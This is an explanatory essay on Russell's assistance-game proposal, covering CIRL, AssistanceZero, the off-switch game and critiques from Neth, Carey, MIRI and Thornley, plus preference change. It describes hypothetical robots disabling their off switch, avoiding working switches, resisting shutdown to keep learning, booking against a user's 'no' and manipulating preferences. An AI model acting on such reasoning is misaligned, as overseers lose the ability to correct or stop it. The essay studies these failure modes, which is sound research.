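# Stuart Russell's proposal to align AI through uncertainty about human preferences

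## What does Russell propose in place of a fixed objective?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, even after the systems become more capable than the people who built them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, proposed one of the best-known approaches. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains it to general readers. The mathematics comes from papers he has written since 2016 with colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group he co-founded.

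Russell proposes that a machine should pursue what people prefer while remaining unsure what that is. Such a machine has reasons to ask questions, watch what people do and let them correct it. Critics doubt that the uncertainty leads to all of these behaviors, and some doubt that preferences are the right thing to aim at.

### The standard model

Russell says that almost all AI follows what he calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine works out which actions best achieve it. A route planner gets a quantity to minimise, such as travel time. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward function (a rule that gives a number to each situation or action) and looks for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell notes that control theorists, statisticians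 and economists work in much the same way. He doesn't deny that the method has been productive, but he objects that it needs someone to write down the objective completely and correctly, which people can do for chess but hardly ever for anything outside a laboratory.

Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that, so even his food turns to gold. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote and on which most of the later theory builds, uses a more everyday example from his textbook. A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The paper also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which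 we really desire".

With a vacuum cleaner this is a nuisance, and the owner switches it off. Russell worries about machines capable enough to foresee being switched off. Russell (2019) sums up the problem in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The forum post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes the longer version, from a debate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person nearby has some small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises the chance of coffee, so the optimal plan includes pressing it, even if the robot has no survival instinct. The argument is correct for this set-up, in which pressing the button carries no penalty and nothing in the objective counts against harming the person. Russell would reply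 that real objectives always leave something out, and a capable optimiser will find whatever it is.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined machine intelligence. They borrowed the definition we use for people, who are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. But machines, unlike people, aren't entitled to pursue their own objectives. We want machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. The standard model is the special case in which we can state those objectives in full.

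### Three principles

*Human Compatible* turns this into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

These principles are guidance for the people who design machines. They are not rules to build into the machines, as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are.

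Russell uses "preference" and "behaviour" broadly. A preference is a ranking of complete futures, and of gambles over them, so it covers everything a person might care about, however far ahead. This matters for some obvious objections, such as the worry that people will become helpless dependants of their machines. If people would rather avoid that, then avoiding it is one of their preferences, and a machine that follows the principles will sometimes decline to tie their shoelaces for them. Behaviour includes choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, artefacts and even social structures, all of which count as evidence of preferences. The machine's prior, meaning its starting probabilities, must give some weight, perhaps a tiny one, to every logically possible preference. This is because Bayes' rule updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a probability that starts at zero stays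 at zero.

Uncertainty alone would not change much. If a robot is split evenly between two reward functions and can never learn which is right, its best plan is to maximise their average, which is just another fixed objective. Russell concedes this, but says the equivalence fails once further evidence about the true objective can arrive. Asking first or waiting can then be worth it, because what the robot learns would change what it does. His model therefore differs from the standard one in that people give the machine information about their preferences while it is running. From this he derives several kinds of good behaviour, including a willingness to let people switch the machine off and a tendency to leave alone parts of the world whose value to people it doesn't know.

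### From watching people to playing a game with them

A machine could infer preferences from behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell had worked on since the late 1990s. IRL starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds behaviour to suit a given reward function. If someone walks to the coffee machine every morning, the reward function presumably gives coffee a high value.

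It is tempting to stop there: let the robot watch, infer the person's reward function, and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot which simply adopted the function as its own would want coffee. That is easy to fix. The robot's objective should be the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and learning only tells the robot more about what the objective contains. (In this sense the objective is still fixed. It just refers to something outside the machine.)

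The other, deeper flaw is that IRL algorithms assume the person is acting efficiently, as if no robot were there, and people don't act like that when they are teaching. Making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot someone has left on the hotplate. A good pupil asks questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does. An algorithm that treats all this as efficient coffee-making will draw the wrong conclusions.

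Their answer is to treat the person and the robot as two players in one game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Later papers mostly say "assistance game". It consists of:

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and another for the robot, A^R;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
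- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that depends on which parameter θ is the true one;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At every step, the human and the robot both observe the state and choose an action. They receive the same reward, each sees what the other did, and the game moves to the next state. θ stays fixed for the whole game, which is a strong assumption about human beings. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and neither behavior has to be specified in the objective.

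*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also analyses how hard it is to find the best pair of strategies. For cooperative games in general, where each player holds private information, the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. In a CIRL game, though, the only private information is θ. The problem can therefore be treated as a planning problem for a single coordinator, who sees everything public and gives each player a rule to follow. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), meaning that the planner can't see the full state. There are only |S| × |Θ| possible states, and the robot's current probabilities over θ summarise everything it needs to remember. This reduces the complexity exponentially, but POMDPs are still hard to solve.

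The simplification also depends on the coordinator, which assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan before the human learns θ, as though someone could program them both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave how two independent players come to coordinate for later work.

### Paperclips and staples

A small game from the same paper shows why acting naturally can be the wrong way to teach. A person and a robot make office supplies, and each moves once. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely, and the person's move is its only evidence about θ.

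If θ = 0.45, the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.55 = 1.10, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples infers that θ is low and makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.55 = 49.50, for a total of 50.60. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of her own move by 0.10 but raises the value of the robot's by 0.50.

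She should switch from two staples to one of each when both plans are worth the same. Two staples followed by 90 staples is worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. Setting these equal gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, about 0.554. Between these limits she should make one of each, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do that only at θ = 0.5. The robot is also right to respond with 50 of each. When it sees one of each, its average estimate of θ is 0.5, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that will get no more evidence should act on its average estimate. From her one move, the robot learns nearly everything it could use. If it knew θ, it would switch to 50 of each at 4/9, about 0.444, close to her own threshold of 0.446.

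"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests this on a larger problem, using simulations with 500 randomly drawn reward settings. In each, a demonstrator moved around a grid, and a robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from those moves before collecting reward on its own. Demonstrations chosen to teach the robot beat "expert" ones on all three measures, including how much reward the robot later missed.

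### Solving the games at scale

The paperclip game can be solved without a computer, but larger games are harder, and for years the theory was well ahead of anything people could build. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), a Berkeley team that includes Russell, report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had handled fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own game has more than 10^400 possible goals.

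It is a building task in a simplified version of Minecraft, the video game in which players place and break blocks. A person and an assistant build a house on the same 11 × 10 × 10 grid, but only the person sees the blueprint. The pair gains a point for each action that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and loses one for each wrong block. The assistant can give some help while knowing little about the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

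The team first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that adjusts behaviour directly from reward, but it failed. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is wrong, so it mainly learns to build nothing. After much tuning, the best version still built only 7% of the house. One of the tweaks was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which the team warned could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

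AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. This search requires a way to predict what happens after each move and how good the result is, and in an assistance game both depend on the unknown θ. AssistanceZero's neural network therefore has two extra outputs, which the search uses to plan. One predicts the person's next action, and the other gives the probability of each type of block at each place in the grid when the house is finished. Working with a simulated person, the trained assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

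The simulated person was hard to get right. Models that pursued reward near-optimally predicted real players badly and built much faster than people do. The team settled on a model that combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. Using that model, they compared AssistanceZero with two rivals trained in ways that resemble how companies build language-model products. One had learned to predict a builder's next action, like code autocomplete. The other had the same training and then learned to imitate an expert human helper, as in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training in which a model copies good example answers. AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions out of 245, while each rival saved only four or five.

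Sixteen real people then built the same house under four conditions in random order. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human helper 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were struck that, after a player corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero would break the other wrong ones itself.

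This is good evidence that assistance games are not hopelessly intractable, but weaker evidence that they beat the alternative people care about, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with RLHF. They explain that raters could hardly judge single moves, such as a step left against a step up. That seems fair, but the comparison matters because they hope to replace RLHF.

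AssistanceZero also has no guarantee of finding a good solution. Two papers from July 2026 give guarantees for narrower games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, studies a game in which a person and an assistant each make one move per round, over many rounds. In each round the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward. The value of θ may change between rounds, provided that the sequence doesn't depend on how they play. The number of possible strategy pairs is exponential, but the problem has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra signal-and-response pair in the assistant's repertoire adds less than the one before. This lets efficient algorithms approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair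 of strategies would have earned in hindsight. The total shortfall from that 63% grows at most like T^(3/4) over T rounds, or like √T if the two sides agree on a code beforehand, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problem that few theorists believe.

One limitation is that both sides have to run the algorithms. Every round, the person must solve the joint problem in her head and carry out her part of the solution. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which is more information than most users will ever give it.

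Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask less of the person, and their example shows what goes wrong when a robot ignores teaching. A person adds one block to a stack of two, and then the robot adds another. The person's goal is either to have both new blocks at the side or to have one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants both at the side and puts hers there. A robot running ordinary IRL treats this as the only sensible move under her true goal and as one of two equally sensible moves under the other, so it considers the move twice as likely under her true goal. If the robot gave her goal probability b beforehand, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, that is still less than a half, so the robot puts its block on top. Neither move gets her what she wants, because if she had started on top, the robot would have put its block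 at the side and made the same wrong shape.

A robot does better if it assumes that the person chooses her move with its reaction in mind. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put the block on top, because that move is unambiguous. The robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants both at the side. A single round of this reasoning provably yields the best possible joint play whenever every goal has its own signal and sending it doesn't lower the payoff. Such games are called action-separable. The paperclip game is not action-separable, because signaling lowered the payoff by 0.10.

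Earlier researchers had warned that robots of this kind are sensitive to whether the person is actually teaching, and the block example shows this. Someone who wants the other shape but doesn't think about signalling will put her block at the side about half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least responsive, so some action will always get her the result she wants. This is a real improvement on the IRL robot, though she still has to find that action. They checked their result by calculation on the block example but have not yet tested it with people.

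This is still some way from a general-purpose assistant. In the Minecraft game θ is a house, and the network learned to guess houses because training supplied the true blueprint each time. In *Human Compatible* θ is a person's ranking of whole futures, and no one has the true ranking to train on. Eighteen recorded sessions may be enough to model how people stack blocks, but they would not go far towards modelling how people argue, hint, change the subject or ask for things they will regret.

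Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach could extend to language models. Chat messages would be the moves, a large collection of written task descriptions would serve as the possible values of θ, one language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the task got done. An assistant trained this way should learn to ask clarifying questions, and fooling the simulated user would not raise its score, because the judge scores against the description. But somebody would have to write descriptions that capture what users want, and the judge would have to apply them properly. The standard model's difficulty of specifying the objective would therefore remain, in the construction of the training set. That difficulty is smallest for their other suggestion, a coding assistant whose hidden goal is a set of tests that the program must pass, because tests are fairly easy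 to write down, unlike most of what people care about.

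## Does uncertainty make a machine accept being switched off?

Russell's main argument for uncertainty is that it removes the coffee robot's reason to disable its off switch. The argument comes from a small model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell.

### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that would be worth U to a person. The robot doesn't know U, which could be negative. It has three options:

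- act at once without consulting her, which yields U;
- do nothing (in effect, switch itself off), which yields 0;
- defer, by announcing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

As in any assistance game, the robot's payoff is whatever the person gets. If she knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Without asking, the robot can only pick the option with the better average. So the proof takes one line:

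E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The value of max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than 0 or the average of U. Its average is higher than both whenever the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. A robot that is already sure of U's sign neither gains nor loses by asking.

*Human Compatible* illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking straight away is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, she will say yes with 60% probability, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

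The robot has a reason to keep the off switch only because the person holding it knows something about U and her decision reflects that knowledge. If the switch went off at random, deferring would yield a mixture of acting and doing nothing, which is never better than the better of the two.

She also has to be good at using it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot certain of U will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. For an uncertain robot and a fallible person, they assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then

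Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how fast that probability rises as U rises. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The first term has to outweigh this loss. It is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions track U closely. People would not want a self-driving car to offer an off switch to an unaccompanied toddler on the way to preschool, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's decisions would not track U.

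Designers should not simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can't tell which action to propose. This problem gets worse the more actions it has to choose from. The paper recommends that the robot's uncertainty be accurate, which is harder to achieve than making the robot very uncertain.

Later work that allows for human error mostly agrees on what affects whether a machine accepts being switched off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the machine's choice as comparing its confidence in its own decision with its confidence in the human's. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, which is a weaker result than proving that uncertainty is enough.

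### Misleading signals

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) argues that uncertainty isn't enough to make a machine accept being switched off. The first of his two objections is that a machine might not value learning. *The Off-Switch Game* compares its result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, which shows that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse free information because evidence sometimes misleads. A machine may also reasonably doubt that it will update correctly, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Any such doubt, however small, makes refusing free information the better choice in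 some situations.

Although nobody has to build risk-averse machines, Neth argues that many people are averse to risk and might want their machines to be too. But this first objection only applies if the robot hears the person's answer and then decides for itself what to do. In the original game, the person's decision takes effect automatically, and deferring does at least as well as the alternatives for *every* value of U. A risk-averse robot would therefore also defer, and wouldn't need to update anything.

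The second objection is harder to answer. People misspeak, lie, deceive themselves and say things for strategic reasons, and a machine with a good model of people will know this. Suppose the assistant is now fairly confident about the hotel and thinks it is worth between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever way her preference goes, asking is worth

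0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%, and the assistant then does better to book without asking.

In the original hotel example, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε for asking and 10 for booking, so the user could be wrong almost 31% of the time before asking stopped being worthwhile. The more confident the machine is, the less human error it takes to make it stop deferring. For any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which the machine stops asking. A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because it makes the user as likely to turn down a hotel she would love as one she would barely like. If her mistakes are mostly about close calls, she can make more of them before asking stops being worthwhile, though there is still a limit.

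Neth's robot satisfies all the assumptions of Good's theorem, so it is always willing to learn more. It refuses to defer because deferring means giving up the option of booking after she says "no". With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer while remaining free to ignore it is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book whatever she said. After a "no", it would assign only a 16% chance to her really wanting the hotel. But it would expect to gain 45 if she did and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking would still have the higher expected value. Showing that a machine has an incentive to listen to us is therefore much weaker than showing that it will do as we say.

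Neth concludes that anyone who wants *provably* beneficial machines faces a dilemma. Under strong assumptions, such as perfect access to people's preferences, one can prove that a machine will defer, but real machines may not meet those assumptions. Weaker assumptions fit more machines but allow much less to be proved. Neth also argues against relying on machines to defer nearly always, because a single failure could be irreversible and misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be rare.

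### Overruling people, and the prior

Russell and three other Berkeley researchers had already argued that a machine shouldn't always defer to people. A self-driving car, for example, should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies a person who repeatedly gives a robot orders, which the robot can follow or not, and which it also uses as evidence about what she wants. The researchers prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that works out her preferences and acts on them will do better for her than one that follows her literal orders. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

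Neth's assistant is right to book by its own standards, but Neth answers that this looks acceptable to the rest of us only if the machine started with a reasonable prior. The off-switch game was appealing because designers who couldn't write down the right objective could rely on the machine to defer. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right, which is presumably about as hard as getting the objective right.

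Milli and colleagues had seen part of this problem. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. The researchers therefore advise giving robots models with too many features rather than too few, and erring on the side of obedience for now. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and then checks whether its model could account for those orders. If not, it keeps obeying.

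Russell's requirement that the prior give every possible preference a nonzero probability is a more general remedy, but it doesn't ensure that the machine defers. Neth's assistant assigns a 10% probability to its user disliking the hotel, and books it anyway. With a nonzero prior, enough evidence could eventually change the machine's estimate, but that evidence may come after the machine has booked the hotel or done something more harmful.

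The requirement also assumes that the rest of the machine works. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example where it doesn't. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates with 2 + 52θ. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it chooses that action over the safe one and over shutting down, whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the robot takes an action worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the person's expected value, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so she expects to lose however she plays. The robot is properly uncertain about θ throughout, but not about whether its formula is correct.

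If the robot is hard-wired to stop on command, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores her, for an expected value of 0.9. But Carey shows that a faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Compensating the robot for being switched off doesn't reliably help. If the compensation is large, even a correctly programmed robot will shut itself down to collect it. If it only matches what the robot would have gained by continuing, even a small benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

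Russell could correctly reply that a broad enough prior would have included both signs. But as Carey points out, nobody can compute with every possible world and every possible value function. Real systems will use approximations, and those have to be free of serious errors too. The trial period from *Should Robots be Obedient?* can also fail. If a robot's model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, the robot will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then keep choosing the bad one. Carey wants a shutdown module that is small enough to verify and works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong, and thinks such a system could be described within the assistance-game framework, but doesn't give a full design.

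### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a related objection that uncertainty makes a machine *corrigible* only while it still has something to learn from people. A corrigible machine cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.

The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an example about office supplies. A machine thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and considers each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers run for the off switch, which is good evidence that they don't want them. The machine could guess between the other two, or make some of each. The case for deference is that it may do better to let itself be shut down, since the people know what they want and will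 pursue it. But the machine could also stay on, find out which of the three they want, and make that. If it is more capable than the people, this is better than shutting down. Since it can foresee that it will eventually learn what they want, it has a reason to protect itself now.

The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the robot can learn about U only by handing over the decision. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, the game's inventors acknowledged that a robot with other sources of the same information may prefer to disable its switch, learn, and only then decide.

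If all three hypotheses are wrong, the result is a disaster, because the machine will work out which office supply people like best and fill the universe with it. Russell first replies that this could happen only with an absurd prior, one that gives zero probability to people wanting anything else. He argues that a machine with a weak prior would ask permission, observe and act cautiously while its beliefs converged on the truth, after which it would need no correction. He adds that even if the prior excluded the true utility function but allowed one "0.1% different", people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts.

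Yudkowsky answers that the machine can stop deferring before it is certain. Once it expects to lose more by gathering further evidence than it would gain, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. MIRI worries that any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down would produce an average far from what people value. The machine would be safe if the rule were perfect, but it wouldn't be corrigible either way, so it would not let anyone fix a mistake in the rule.

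Russell is right about a machine that has learned human preferences correctly. If it refuses to switch off, that is because switching off would be bad for people, and few would object if they knew what it knew. Such a machine would also be patient, because if it stood to influence the distant future, even a small chance of learning something important about human preferences would justify a long wait. But people want an off switch mainly in case the learning goes wrong, and in that case his reply offers no protection. The 0.1% figure doesn't help much either. Russell defines "0.1% different" to mean that people end up with at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, so they do well by definition. The dispute is over whether a small mistake in what the machine learns leads to a small loss, and the story of King Midas is a warning that it may not.

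In his other reply, Russell returns to the game and argues that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the machine should propose it and let people refuse, unless it is already sure what they would decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he asks, "what's the issue?" This reply works if the machine trusts people to judge whether it should continue, but a machine that has misunderstood them may not trust them, for the reasons that Neth and Carey give.

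Alex Turner, who had spent two summers at CHAI, takes a middle position in *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book. Turner thinks Russell partly answers the objection by insisting that the machine be able to represent people's true preferences. If it can, and if it can extract them from behaviour, then perhaps its eventual refusal to be corrected is fine. But Turner worries that the approach needs many components to be right enough, including the model of human mistakes and even the machine's idea of which thing in the world is the human. This seems the fairest verdict, because uncertainty protects people well against mistakes the designers allowed for but much less well against others.

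### When the machine knows more

So far the person has known everything relevant about the action, but in practice a capable machine will often know things that she doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a paper on how to divide decisions between people and AI agents, reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to such cases. They found that private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown.

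Even if a user is perfectly rational and her assistant shares her goal, she can be better off if it sometimes bypasses her. Suppose only the assistant knows whether a hotel room is discounted, only the user knows whether she needs it, and the assistant can't tell her the price. The room is equally likely to be discounted or full-price, and she is equally likely to need it or not. A discounted room is worth 5 to her if she needs it and 1 if she doesn't. A full-price room is worth 1 if she needs it and −3 if she doesn't. Not booking is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, she says yes when she needs the room. When she doesn't, she faces an even chance of 1 or −3, so she says no and misses the discounted rooms that were worth having. Her average is then 1.5. If the assistant books discounted rooms without asking and asks only about full-price ones, her average is 1.75, the highest possible.

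If the assistant could tell her the price, always asking would also yield 1.75. The problem therefore comes from information the machine has but can't communicate. A hotel assistant may have very little of it, but a machine whose plans draw on more evidence than any person could read could have a great deal. People can't tell from the outside whether a machine is bypassing them because it has better information or because it has misunderstood what they want.

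### Shutdown without uncertainty about preferences

Some researchers therefore want to secure shutdown by other means. *The Oversight Game* mentions a 2025 proposal by Nayebi, which ranks the machine's aims in strict order of priority and provably meets a set of corrigibility criteria without relying on uncertainty about preferences. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems show that this is hard to achieve, because agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

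Thornley proposes dropping one of those conditions, the assumption that the agent has a preference between any two outcomes. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer making more money to making less within a one-day run or within a ten-day run, but it would have no preference between a one-day run and a ten-day run. It would then have no reason to use resources to get a longer run. If disabling the button uses up resources, the agent ends up with less at every length, so it leaves the button alone. Carey's problem about reusing the parts returns if disabling the button brings a benefit at every length.

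This kind of agent doesn't need a good prior over human preferences or an accurate model of human error, so it could still shut down in cases where an assistance-game machine had completely misunderstood people. But it needs a training method that reliably produces its unusual preferences. The design also conflicts with Russell's first principle, because people care how long a useful machine keeps running, and a machine whose only objective is to satisfy their preferences would have to care too.

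## What if preferences change, can be manipulated or conflict?

So far we have assumed that the machine helps one person whose preferences stay the same. Real preferences change, sometimes because of what machines do, and most decisions affect more than one person. Russell offers tentative answers to both problems in "Complications: Us", a chapter of *Human Compatible*.

### Plasticity

Russell calls preferences "plastic", meaning that people form and change them through experience. An assistance game can't represent such changes, because θ, the variable for what the person wants, stays fixed throughout. Suppose a woman asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. A few months later she asks for a burger. θ could describe what she wanted then or what she wants now, and the game gives no reason to pick either.

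Russell asks whether the machine should act on a person's preferences from 2022, their changed preferences in 2035 or some average of the two. It can't just prevent change, because babies are born with nothing like an adult's preferences. Russell thinks we acquire ours partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, adopting preferences that would explain how the people around us behave. But he finds it hard to explain how changing your preferences can be rational, since it makes your future self less likely to do what you want now.

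Plasticity also allows a machine that aims to satisfy people to change their preferences instead of the world. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, argues that social media algorithms already change users' preferences. Companies typically design these algorithms to maximise the probability that users click on what they see. Russell says an algorithm does this better by making users more predictable than by looking for items they like, and people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

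Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of optimising for click-through, which is a strong claim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. It is much easier to show that the incentive exists than that it has caused this damage.

Russell tentatively suggests several remedies. One, according to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a forum post summarising the last third of the book, is to have the machine pursue people's preferences themselves instead of a proxy. This helps when the proxy is clicks, which are a poor measure of what people want. It doesn't help if the machine changes the preferences, because the person is then truly satisfied.

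Another approach is to ask which whole life a person would choose if she could watch each one as a film. But she might choose differently at 20 and at 60, so the machine still has to decide when to ask her. Russell also considers having machines learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable. For example, someone might welcome the way an education changes her preferences but resent an advertising campaign that does the same. This seems the most promising of the three approaches, although a machine could also influence which changes people find acceptable.

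### Which Bob should the machine serve?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, model changing preferences mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a set of world states S, a set of machine actions A and a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so the machine's action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the world.

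In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and rates each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further showing at +100. If the machine does nothing, he returns to his original state. Let doing nothing be worth 0, and let the machine act ten times.

One reasonable standard is to judge each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment. Showing him conspiracy theories every time then scores −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, so the machine should do it. Another reasonable standard is to judge every moment by the preferences Bob had at the start. The same plan then scores 10 × (−100) = −1,000, so the machine should do nothing.

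Most readers will side with the original Bob. But suppose the machine gives a child piano lessons, which she hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would side with her later self. So we can't determine from the mathematics alone which standard is right.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
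| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person's as they would have developed without the machine | Gives up on improving that development |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how preferences develop | Often allows little except inaction |
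| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the machine less capable and still allows some manipulation |
| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

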